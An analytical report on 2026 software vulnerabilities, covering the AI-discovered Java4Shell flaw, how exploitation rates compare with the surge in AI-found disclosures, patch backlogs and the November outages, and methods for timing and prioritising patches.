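Less than four weeks after the PHP release, Calif disclosed another flaw in software that much of the internet depends on. Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) was a memory error in OpenJDK, the free software that runs Java programs. It could let a stranger take over some servers without a password. Calif's researcher Quang Luong found it in about an hour with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and built a first working exploit in two more hours. The AI use cost less than $200 in total, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*.

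On 17 November Oracle, which leads Java's development, released the fix in a scheduled update that covered 652 flaws across its products. OpenJDK published an advisory and Calif published a technical explanation the same day. That evening the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told organisations to patch immediately.

This secret also leaked, though apparently with less disruption. The Hacker News' *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today as Critical OpenJDK RCE (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) reported the CVE number before Oracle had released the patch or confirmed the flaw. The security firm watchTowr had flagged the flaw as a way to take over servers remotely and named the affected versions of OpenJDK, according to The Daily Tech Feed's *Oracle Rolling Out Critical Java Patch* (2026). These details were more useful to attackers than the bare CVE numbers in the PHP leak, but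 attackers had less time to act on them because the fix arrived the same day.

Oracle had announced the update in advance, so operators could set aside time for it, and the leak did not force anyone to change the date. This time, Calif released its demonstration videos with its advisory, when a fix was available. It also withheld the exploits it had built for individual products until users had a chance to upgrade. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) lists several widely used business programs that Calif had successfully attacked.

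Withholding those exploits probably gave operators some time, because attackers have to adapt the method to each product. But the delay may have been short. Calif reported that AI agents had built most of its exploits almost unaided, and other people could use similar agents once they had read its explanation. Gal Elbaz of Oligo Security told Otto that organisations should block attacks by other means while they installed the patch.

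An embargo on the Java release could not easily have included every company that builds a copy of Java into its own products, because that would have meant sharing the secret with a very large number of companies. Leaving them out meant that some customers had to wait for a second update. CISA urged operators to look for these built-in copies as well as for Java they had installed themselves.

When Otto's article appeared on 17 November, nobody had reported an attack using the Java flaw. This is only weak evidence that the release went better than PHP's, because reports of attacks can take time to appear. Corvin's report of the compromised firewalls came a week after the PHP fix.

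## Whether more discovered flaws mean more attacks

In the first nine months of 2026, recorded exploitation of vulnerabilities grew much more slowly than the number disclosed. British and American agencies then reported a rise in attacks by people using AI. Those attackers seem to have relied mostly on familiar weaknesses, and there is little sign so far that the growing number of newly discovered flaws caused the rise.

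### How long attackers take

Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. People often confuse it with time to patch, which is how long operators take to install a fix. Security firms also measure how long an intruder already inside a network takes to reach other machines or steal data. That can be less than an hour even if the intruder got in through a flaw that had been public for years.

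Any average of the time from disclosure to first attack depends on how the analyst counts flaws that were attacked before disclosure. Suppose three flaws were first attacked 60 days before disclosure, 5 days after and 25 days after. If the early attack counts as −60, the mean is −10 days. If it counts as zero, the mean is 10 days. The median, or middle value, is 5 days in both cases. If the analyst leaves the early attack out, the mean and the median are both 15 days. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even when most attacks follow disclosure.

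VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The median time to exploit was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The mean was probably far higher, because 55 of the flaws had been public for more than four years before the first known attack, and they alone would add over 160 days to it. CyberScoop called the medians averages, which many readers would take as means.

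The median also depends on which flaws the analyst includes. The table, calculated from VulnCheck's counts, shows how the median changes when the later or earlier attacks are excluded.

| Flaws included | Number | Median time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 495 | 80 days |
| Only those first attacked after the day of publication | 379 | More than 80 days |
| Only those first attacked before publication or within a year after it | 347 | 1 to 31 days |
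| Only those first attacked before publication or within 31 days after it | 191 | Zero or less |

This helps explain why the security company Rapid7 arrived at a much shorter time. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Rapid7's average for the third quarter as three days. Rapid7 tracked only 43 newly exploited flaws, all of high or critical severity. A single flaw first attacked a year after disclosure would have raised the mean by more than eight days, so Rapid7 probably left such flaws out, counted attacks before disclosure as negative times, or used a median. Its figure describes serious flaws that attackers exploit quickly, while VulnCheck's includes old flaws and many flaws in add-ons for website software.

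VulnCheck's median could have fallen because attackers turned from old flaws to recent ones, even if they got no faster at building exploits. Over the same period, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

### What attackers learn from a fix

The code changed in a fix shows attackers where the mistake was, and often what kind of mistake it was. If the new version checks the length of an input, for example, the old one probably mishandled input that was too long. An attacker still has to find a way to reach that code from outside and make the attack work reliably. That used to take a specialist, but Mythos did it for a Windows flaw in about half an hour.

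AI can also help attackers choose which fixes to study. Before June, Microsoft's monthly updates covered about 100 flaws on average. The September update covered 975 and the October update 1,415, according to *There's only so much code*, a Cisco Talos review (Dontje, 2026). Few people could examine that many changes by hand before operators installed the update, but a model can quickly pick out the ones that look useful.

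Defenders' discoveries can lead to attacks, because a public fix can alert attackers to a flaw that nobody had noticed for twenty years. But if defenders had not found the flaw, an attacker might have, and operators would then have had no fix.

Attackers can move very quickly when a flaw affects popular software. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used tools for building websites, became public in December 2025. Cisco Talos saw attacks around the time of disclosure, and within weeks it was the most targeted vulnerability Cisco tracked that year. A Cisco executive thought AI had probably helped, because large-scale attacks followed the first demonstration so soon. That is plausible, but the speed of the attacks alone doesn't prove it.

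### Testing the case for alarm

The alarm of summer 2026 rested on the claims that AI finds more flaws, that attackers build and use exploits for them, and that the attacks come before operators have patched. Axios warned in July that organisations might have only hours to act. Attacks will rise in step with discoveries only if all of these claims hold.

The increase in discovered flaws is well established. Epoch AI (2026) reports that notable organisations published around 2,500 CVEs of high or critical severity in July. That was about five times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement.

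These flaws are less certain to become useful exploits. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* explains that an attacker has to confirm the flaw, build a reliable exploit, match it to a target and fit it into an attack that is worth the effort. Attackers prefer flaws that they can use remotely or that affect widely used software. AI makes exploits easier to build, but a flaw in a rarely used program still gives attackers few targets. In 2025, Recorded Future identified 446 actively exploited flaws, compared with nearly 50,000 disclosed that year.

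To measure how often attackers exploit AI-discovered flaws, VulnCheck combined its own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries, then checked the combined list against its catalogue of exploited flaws. By July, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. They had exploited one of the 126 that came from Anthropic's published findings. VulnCheck put the rate for other flaws at 1.4% and concluded that AI-discovered flaws were about as likely to be exploited.

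These two rates are not really comparable. VulnCheck calculated the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws of any age that entered its catalogue during the half-year by the number of CVEs published in that time. The AI-discovered flaws were probably mostly recent, so a fairer comparison would be with other recent flaws. About 200 CVEs came under attack within 31 days of publication, out of roughly 35,000 published in the half-year, which is about 0.6%. Attackers may therefore have used AI-discovered flaws more often than other new ones, perhaps because researchers use AI to search popular software. But some of the AI-discovered flaws had been public for longer than 31 days, and with only 14 cases, the 1.3% is consistent with a true rate between about 0.8% and 2.2%.

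The study also leaves out flaws whose finders didn't mention using AI, and it ends before disclosures rose sharply in July and August. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse: Discovery ≠ Exploitation* (Rosendahl, 2026), from Cisco Talos, covers those months. It compares the number of CVEs with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. By the end of September, CVEs were up 105% on a year earlier and KEV entries were up 37%.

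A 37% increase still means considerably more urgent work, and it follows a 30% increase the year before. But KEV entries would have doubled if exploitation had grown as fast as disclosure. Rosendahl also found no surge in attacks before disclosure. Of the 2026 flaws in the catalogue, 29% were added on the day they were published, only two percentage points more than in 2025.

Other counts also show a gap between flaws discovered and flaws exploited. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new high- and critical-severity CVEs in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40. Of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September update, attackers had exploited three when Dontje wrote, about six weeks later. In June, FIRST found that the share of CVEs needing fast action was holding steady, but these later figures suggest that it has since fallen.

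*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, putting vulnerabilities ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual breach report. The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the AI models of 2026 played no part in them.

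A share can also rise without more attacks of that kind if other kinds become rarer, and it can change quickly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers got in through flaws in public-facing services in 62% of the cases Cisco's responders handled in the third quarter of 2025, when one large campaign dominated, and in nearly 40% the next quarter. Still, Verizon's figure shows that software flaws were already a leading way into networks before AI began finding them in bulk.

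The last claim is that attackers exploit flaws faster than companies patch them. Verizon said that AI had cut the time defenders have from months to hours. That can be true of the fastest attacks, but the time varied widely across the 495 flaws VulnCheck counted. Attackers had used 116 of them by the day they were published, so operators could not have prevented those first attacks by patching faster. Attacks on another 75 began within 31 days, while the median company took 43 days to patch a critical flaw in 2025. The other 304, or 61%, had been public for more than a month when attacks began, and about half of those for more than a year.

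Attackers can keep using old flaws because many machines never get the fix. One of the ten flaws that Cisco saw attackers target most in 2025 was 12 years old. Rosendahl found that a third of the exploited flaws in his review dated from 2025 or earlier. Cisco Talos (2026) had put that share at 46% at the end of June, but some decline is expected because more flaws carry a 2026 number as the year goes on.

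### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

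Both statements can be right, because AI can help attackers without finding new software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers using AI agents with software built for authorised security testing. They run it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission.

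The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. The NCSC's examples were a forgotten key, which works like a password between programs, and an unprotected interface through which programs exchange data. Either might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. Such weaknesses usually lie in how one organisation has set up its systems, so they generally have no CVE number and a software maintainer can't patch them.

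According to the NCSC, standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents also make a lot of noise on a network, which makes them easy to detect. But this evidence covers only attacks the NCSC knows of, and it is less likely to have noticed quieter ones. It also warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes a broad shift towards largely automated attacks. Since at least October, attackers had used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that "super intelligence" here means AI and that the wording follows an executive order by the Trump administration. AI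 agents handled several phases of a break-in, from studying the target to stealing data. One sign of such an attack is that the intruder immediately uses any login details it finds, which again requires no new software flaw.

The FBI named no victims and gave no number of attacks. Skinner reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools but said only that they were spread across federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. A rise in AI-assisted attacks may also be larger than the rise in attacks overall, because some attackers will have used AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

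Newly discovered flaws played some part in the autumn's attacks. Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, which researchers had found with AI, began before the fix came out. The FBI's advice also includes fixing vulnerabilities. But neither agency has said how many of the break-ins involved a flaw that AI had found.

### Why recorded exploitation has stayed low

Attackers may not have started using the new flaws yet. In VulnCheck's sample, 30% of the flaws had been public for over a year before the first known attack, so any count for 2026 is incomplete. VulnCheck partly allowed for this by comparing flaws at the same age. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws had been published.

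Attackers' later access to the best models may have affected that comparison. They could not download a model comparable to Mythos until November, so most of the exploitation figures cover a period when defenders had the better tools. In early December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations.

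Poor detection could also keep the count of exploited flaws low. A flaw enters a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only if somebody notices an attack, works out which flaw the attacker used and reports it. VulnCheck runs vulnerable servers as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against those decoys. CISA's catalogue included only 12 of those 61. The 37% growth that Rosendahl found therefore comes from a list that omits many exploited flaws.

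An incomplete list can show the trend correctly if it misses about the same share every year. Exploitation could have grown as fast as disclosure without being noticed only if detection had become much worse, which is possible. Security companies write rules that recognise attempts to use particular flaws, and Dontje reports that Talos has had to put more resources into having these rules ready in time for critical vendors such as Microsoft. Attacks that use a flaw without a rule are easier to miss. A large wave of criminal break-ins would still be hard to overlook, because victims lose data or find their systems locked. Undetected exploitation is more likely in espionage against a few chosen targets.

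Some of the growth in catalogues of exploited flaws may also reflect better reporting. VulnCheck links much of the increase since 2024 to companies that began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. One of those companies, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws.

The remaining explanation is that attackers have had little use for more flaws. A criminal group that can already get in with stolen passwords or old vulnerabilities gains little from a thousand new vulnerabilities. It still has to choose victims, move through their networks and turn the access into money. This probably explains much of the gap up to September, since Rapid7's count of newly exploited serious flaws rose only from 40 in the second quarter to 43 in the third, while disclosures rose sharply.

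AI agents can now do some of that work. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter involved operational use of AI, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets and objectives, according to Pogorelec. Attacks that the NCSC and the FBI have described since then suggest that agents are taking on more of the work. If a shortage of skilled labour has kept attackers from using most published flaws, cheaper agents could let them use many more, including old ones that operators never patched. An early sign would be a rise in the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, which has stayed near 200 per half-year since 2024.

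## Why patch backlogs grow and what faster patching costs

Attackers can keep exploiting an old flaw until every operator has installed the fix. An operator's patch backlog is the set of known fixes and reported flaws it has not yet dealt with. Backlogs were common long before 2026. Operators delay some patches deliberately, because a new patch can itself shut a system down.

People describe backlogs by size, age or risk, and one can fall while another rises. Size depends on what the operator counts. One flaw on 3,000 laptops is a single entry in a list of flaws but 3,000 entries in a list of repairs, so two companies' totals are rarely comparable. Age is how long the entries have been waiting, and risk is the harm attackers could do through the unpatched flaws. If a company postpones one update to its internet-facing firewall to make time for 400 routine updates on office laptops, it ends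 the month with a smaller backlog but possibly a greater risk.

### How a backlog grows

Each month, a patch backlog changes by the number of fixes that arrive minus the number that staff install. Suppose 500 fixes arrive each month and staff can install 550. If an AI scan then adds 2,000 fixes at once, staff can install only 50 of them a month on top of the usual 500, so clearing them takes 40 months. If staff could install 750 fixes a month, 36% more, they could clear 250 of the extra fixes each month and finish in eight months, 80% less time.

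If arrivals instead rise permanently to 1,000 new fixes a month, the original staff fall behind by 450 every month and have a backlog of 5,400 after a year. Even the larger staff fall behind by 250 a month.

When staff install fixes as fast as they arrive, the average wait in months is roughly the backlog divided by the number of fixes installed each month. If an operator has 1,500 open fixes and installs 500 a month, the average wait is about three months. Individual waits can vary widely, and staff who always take the newest urgent fix first may leave others untouched for years.

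Companies were slow to patch even before the AI models of 2026. Verizon reported a median repair time of 43 days for critical flaws in 2025, and such medians usually leave out unfinished repairs. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organisations fully repaired only about 54% of a set of exploited flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, over the year.

Less urgent flaws wait much longer. *Prioritization to Prediction* (Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, 2019) found that a typical organisation, large or small, closed about one in ten of its open vulnerabilities each month. At that rate, a backlog that stays the same size is about ten times the number of new vulnerabilities each month, and the average wait is about ten months.

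If operators kept closing a tenth of their open flaws each month and the number of new flaws arriving each month doubled, the backlog would eventually double and then level off. It would take about seven months to get halfway to its new level, so much of the effect of the summer 2026 disclosures would appear only in 2027. This projection assumes that staff close more flaws each month as the backlog grows, which they can do only where one update fixes many flaws at once.

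### More flaws in each update

Microsoft's monthly updates grew from fixing about 100 flaws each before June 2026 to fixing 1,415 in October. Counts for July range from 570 to 622, depending on the method. Counters often disagree, for example, about whether to include flaws that Microsoft's Edge browser inherits from Chrome's code.

Operators install updates rather than individual fixes, so their work did not grow fourteenfold. Windows updates are cumulative, so each monthly package contains all the current fixes for that version of Windows. A computer needs one installation and usually one restart whether the package fixes 50 flaws or 500. Other Microsoft products, such as databases and mail servers, have their own updates, so an operator that runs many of them has more to install than one that runs only Windows.

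A larger package still changes more code, so staff have more to test. They also can't install only some of the changes. If one change stops a warehouse's printers from working, the operator has to accept the fault, work around it or remove the package, and removing it reopens every flaw the package fixed.

When a company writes its own software, it has to write, test and install each repair itself. Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reports that the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors for this kind of work during the second quarter of 2026 and did not count them as permanent staff. Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, told CNBC on 14 October that the contractors joined 3,000 technical staff who were already working on the flaws.

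Moynihan said he had feared the bank could not get through everything Mythos had found quickly enough, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026). In October the contractors were still at work, but he did not expect to need them in the long run. If he is right that the flaws are a wave rather than a lasting rise, temporary staff are a sensible answer. In the example above, a third more capacity would raise the monthly total from 550 to about 733 and clear the wave in under nine months instead of 40. The bank has not said how many flaws it had to fix, so outsiders can't check how well the example fits. Contractors who don't know a bank's systems will also probably achieve less at first than its own staff.

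The cost is also unclear. Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, writes that the bank spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but this includes work to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. CBINEWS puts the combined figure at over $200 million and notes that Moynihan did not split it, so nobody can calculate a cost per flaw or per contractor from it.

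### Where the time goes

The first task is to find out which machines a flaw affects. By mid-November the year's new CVEs had averaged more than 300 a day, most of them in software that a given operator does not run. Staff, or a tool they trust, must rule those out before starting on the rest. An incomplete inventory slows this down, as some operators found after the PHP release in October.

Staff then test the update by installing it on a copy of the system and checking that the programs the organisation depends on still work. The copy usually has less traffic, fewer users and different hardware than the original, so some faults appear only after the update reaches the real machines.

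Then the update has to wait for a maintenance window, a period when the operator has agreed that a system may be unavailable. With one window a month, a fix that arrives at a random moment waits about 15 days on average, however fast the staff work. With one window a quarter, the average is about 45 days. If a chemical plant stops its production line once a year, a fix for that line waits six months on average.

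Old and industrial systems can wait even longer for patches. A hospital scanner or a pump controller may run an operating system that its supplier no longer supports. If a fix exists, the hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before installing it, because an untested change could affect patients. Some flaws in these systems will stay in the backlog until the organisation replaces the machine.

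Finally, staff need to verify that the repair worked. A server can keep running the old code in memory after an update is installed, until someone restarts it. Laptops that were switched off miss the update and have to get it later. If a team counts installations instead of checked repairs, its backlog will look smaller than it is.

Extra staff help with locating affected machines, testing patches and verifying fixes. They help much less when a patch must wait for a yearly shutdown or the manufacturer's approval. An operator that hires a third more staff may therefore increase its patching capacity for its oldest systems by far less than a third. It can shorten the queue for other systems only by restarting them more often or testing less.

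### The outages of November 2026

Both of those shortcuts can cause outages, and many people thought they had done so in mid-November. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine organisations whose systems failed between 12 and 17 November, including Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. American officials said the failures were not cyberattacks. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told lawmakers they were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

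"Technical changes" covers much more than security patches. Hochstein found that reporters had explicitly linked only one of the nine outages, the NSA's, to work on vulnerabilities.

| Organisation | Start | Published cause | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | A defect from a July software fix, exposed by heavy load | Microsoft traced it to a fix but did not describe this as a security fix |
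| FAA | 13 November | Replacement of network equipment | None published |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A "software bug" | Suspected, on indirect evidence |
| NSA | 17 November | PHP patches | Confirmed by Clayton and by unnamed sources |
| Apple | 17 November | An "internal update" | Unknown, because Apple did not give the update's purpose |

The NSA's classified internal network was disrupted for three days. In Matishak (2026), *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, Clayton says some systems did not come back online as expected after staff patched them. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the disruption to the same cause, citing several other sources. According to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026), the agency itself described only a temporary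 decline in performance during scheduled maintenance and did not mention PHP.

The failure was disruptive, although no one has reported any data loss. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening. A source told Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that the network was working again by the second day, but that managers were still staggering arrivals because logging in strained it most. The article quotes no official on these remaining problems. Sources also said that national security work continued.

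It is less clear whether the NSA hurried. In October it published advice to install the critical PHP patches. Its network failed 27 days after PHP's emergency release, which is shorter than the 43-day median but does not suggest a rush. Nobody has said when the agency started patching or how it tested. The case shows that a security patch can disable a large network four weeks after its release, even after thousands of other operators have installed it.

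Microsoft's outage lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Most users of its Exchange Online email service could not open their mailboxes. In a preliminary review, Microsoft traced one contributing fault to a fix for its gateway servers, which direct incoming traffic. It had begun installing the fix in July and saw no problem for more than three months, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026).

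Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that combined to trigger the hidden defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then failed in the same way, until more than four in five were down. Noureen's *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they relied largely on older hardware, and it was more likely to occur on newer machines with more processor cores.

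Noureen writes that Microsoft could not simply return to the previous version and had to develop a targeted fix, but EconoTimes reports that engineers restored the gateway code to a version that had worked. Both may be true if Microsoft restored the old code for the faulty part and kept its other changes since July. Either way, an update that has been in place for months is hard to undo.

The FAA's outage has the weakest link to patching, because it followed a hardware upgrade and nothing published suggests that a software flaw prompted the upgrade. On 13 November the agency stopped all departures in the US after work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas flooded its network with data and overwhelmed an older system. According to Hochstein, the leading explanation is that a new router triggered about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds.

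It is less clear whether patching caused JPMorgan Chase's outage. The bank blamed a bug in its on-premises systems and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack. The *Washington Sun* reported that Wall Street executives and NSA sources had told Congress that security updates had caused the outages. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, repeats this report and quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for". This reporting supports a general link between patching and the banks' troubles, but it does not identify a specific update that broke Chase's systems.

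On 24 November, Moynihan also attributed recent banking glitches to security updates that banks were installing in real time, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. He is better placed to know what caused problems at his own bank than at Chase. Banks also have some reason to prefer this explanation, since an outage caused by urgent security work sounds more responsible than one caused by an ordinary mistake.

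The number of failures in one week is not strong evidence either. Large systems fail regularly, and some of that week's failures had unrelated causes. At Workday, which runs payroll software, a disaster recovery site wrote to live databases by mistake. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that the website Downdetector received 6.4 million outage reports from US users that week. Downdetector's research chief nevertheless saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, while Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch.

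Of the five outages, one followed from security patches, one from a software fix of unstated purpose and one from new network equipment. Apple's followed from an update that may or may not have concerned security, and patching is a plausible but unproven cause of Chase's. Vasant Dhar of New York University told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages. Full reports from Chase and Apple could still show that either company's outage followed from security patches.

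Installing more updates raises the chance of a failure, even if only the NSA's outage came from a security patch. If one update in 200 breaks something important, an operator that installs 20 a month has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure each month. At 100 a month, the chance is about 39%, and it will be higher if staff test each update less carefully to keep up.

### When to install a patch

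In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie and colleagues (2002) compared the expected losses from patching immediately and from waiting. An expected loss is the chance of a bad event multiplied by the damage it would do. An operator who patches immediately risks installing a faulty patch, a risk that tends to fall over time as other users find the faults and the maintainer fixes them. An operator who waits risks a break-in through the open flaw, and that risk grows with each day of delay. From the data of the time, the researchers concluded that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to patch.

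The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new patch has an 8% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000. Installing it on the day of release then carries an expected loss of $8,000, which halves with each week the operator waits. Suppose also that once attackers have an exploit, an operator without the patch has a 0.1% chance each day of a break-in that costs $1 million, so each further day of waiting adds $1,000 to the expected loss. The table shows the combined expected loss for three dates on which attacks might begin.

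| Day of patching | Attacks begin on day 21 | Attacks begin on day 7 | Attacks begin on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 7 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 |
| 14 | $2,000 | $9,000 | $16,000 |
| 21 | $1,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| 28 | $7,500 | $21,500 | $28,500 |

The less time attackers need to develop an exploit, the earlier the operator should patch. If they need three weeks, the best day to patch is day 21, when most faults in the patch are known. If they need one week, the best day is day 7. If they have an exploit at release, the operator should patch immediately.

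It also raises the lowest expected loss operators can achieve from $1,000 to $4,000 and then to $8,000, and in each case the entire loss comes from faulty patches. Faster attackers can thus cost operators money through outages even when no break-in succeeds. Some increase in outages during 2026 would be consistent with operators making a reasonable choice.

The best time to patch depends as much on the cost of an outage as on the speed of attackers. If a faulty patch would cost $1 million instead of $100,000, perhaps because it would stop a factory, the expected loss from patching on day 0 is $80,000. Waiting a week cuts that by $40,000 and adds only $7,000 in attack risk. The best time to patch is then about three weeks after release, even if attackers are active from the start. Advice to patch everything within hours or days can therefore suit an office laptop but not a computer that controls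 a furnace, which may need some other protection until it is patched.

Real operators don't know when attacks will begin. Attackers had used about a quarter of the flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws by the day of publication, and they first used most of the others more than a month later. Most published flaws never appear in such a catalogue. Waiting three weeks to patch would have been harmless for most flaws and disastrous for a few, so an operator needs to estimate each flaw's risk of attack.

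The model also assumes that waiting reveals faults. Microsoft's gateway defect stayed hidden for over three months, and only Microsoft's own configuration could have exposed it, so waiting for other users to complain would not have helped. Waiting also works only if others install the patch first. If every operator holds a patch for a week, they will all know little more on day 7 than they did at release.

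Installing an update in stages partly solves this problem. The operator patches a small, varied group of machines first and watches them for some hours before continuing with the rest, so faults appear while they affect only a few users. The first group has to include the newest and oldest hardware and enough real traffic, which Microsoft's tests lacked. A tested way to restore the previous version also limits the harm, because a ten-minute outage does much less damage than a day-long one.

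A long backlog can keep an operator from installing a patch on the day it calculated was best. If the operator chooses day 7 but its patches wait three months on average, staff can meet that date only by moving the patch ahead of others, which then wait longer.

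## Deciding which flaws to fix first

A flaw's priority is its place in the order in which an operator deals with its backlog. It should depend on several things that people often confuse. Severity is the harm a flaw could do if somebody exploited it. Likelihood of attack is the chance that somebody will exploit it within a given time. Exposure is whether attackers can reach the particular machine that has the flaw.

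A flaw's severity is roughly the same for everyone who runs the software, but its exposure can differ from one server to the next. A flaw that scores 9.8 for severity can wait if it is on a test machine with no network connection, but one that scores 6.5 on a public login page needs fixing the same day if attackers are already using it elsewhere.

### How the main methods work

CVSS measures severity only. In version 3.1, which is still the most widely used, each answer to the assessor's questions has a fixed weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. For a flaw that affects only the program containing it, they are:

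- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × attack difficulty × privileges needed × user action needed
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the damage to the secrecy of data, the correctness of data and the working of the service
- Score = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw that a stranger can easily exploit over a network, without a password or a click by the victim, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If it also causes total loss on all three kinds of damage, its impact is 5.87 and its score is 9.8. If the victim has to click on something, the last weight falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. Operators can adjust the score for the importance of their own systems. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users in which people disagreed with one another and sometimes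 with their own earlier ratings.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes free of charge, estimates how likely it is that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model uses the flaw's age, its vendor, words in its description, its CVSS answers, online mentions, published exploit code and records of past attacks. It produces a score between 0 and 1 that changes daily. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of an attack somewhere in the world, so it is a poor guide to any one operator's risk. But if an operator has 100 flaws with that score and the chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere within the month.

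CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is simpler, because a flaw is either on the list, with the date CISA added it, or not. CISA started the list in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to patch the flaws on it by set dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A listing is good evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but teams can infer little about a flaw's safety from its absence. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports signs of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, while CISA's list had 984 entries in August 2023. Hellsten and colleagues note that a dangerous flaw can stay off the list because, for example, it has no patch.

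Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, replaces the score with a decision tree. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the four questions in CISA's version:

- Are attackers using the flaw, is there only a public demonstration or known method, or neither?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
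- Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
- How much would an attack harm the organisation's essential work and people's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" mean staff can patch on the normal schedule, though "Track*" flaws need closer monitoring. "Attend" means patching sooner than normal, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible. A manager who disagrees with a label can see which answer produced it, which is harder with a probability from a machine-learning model.

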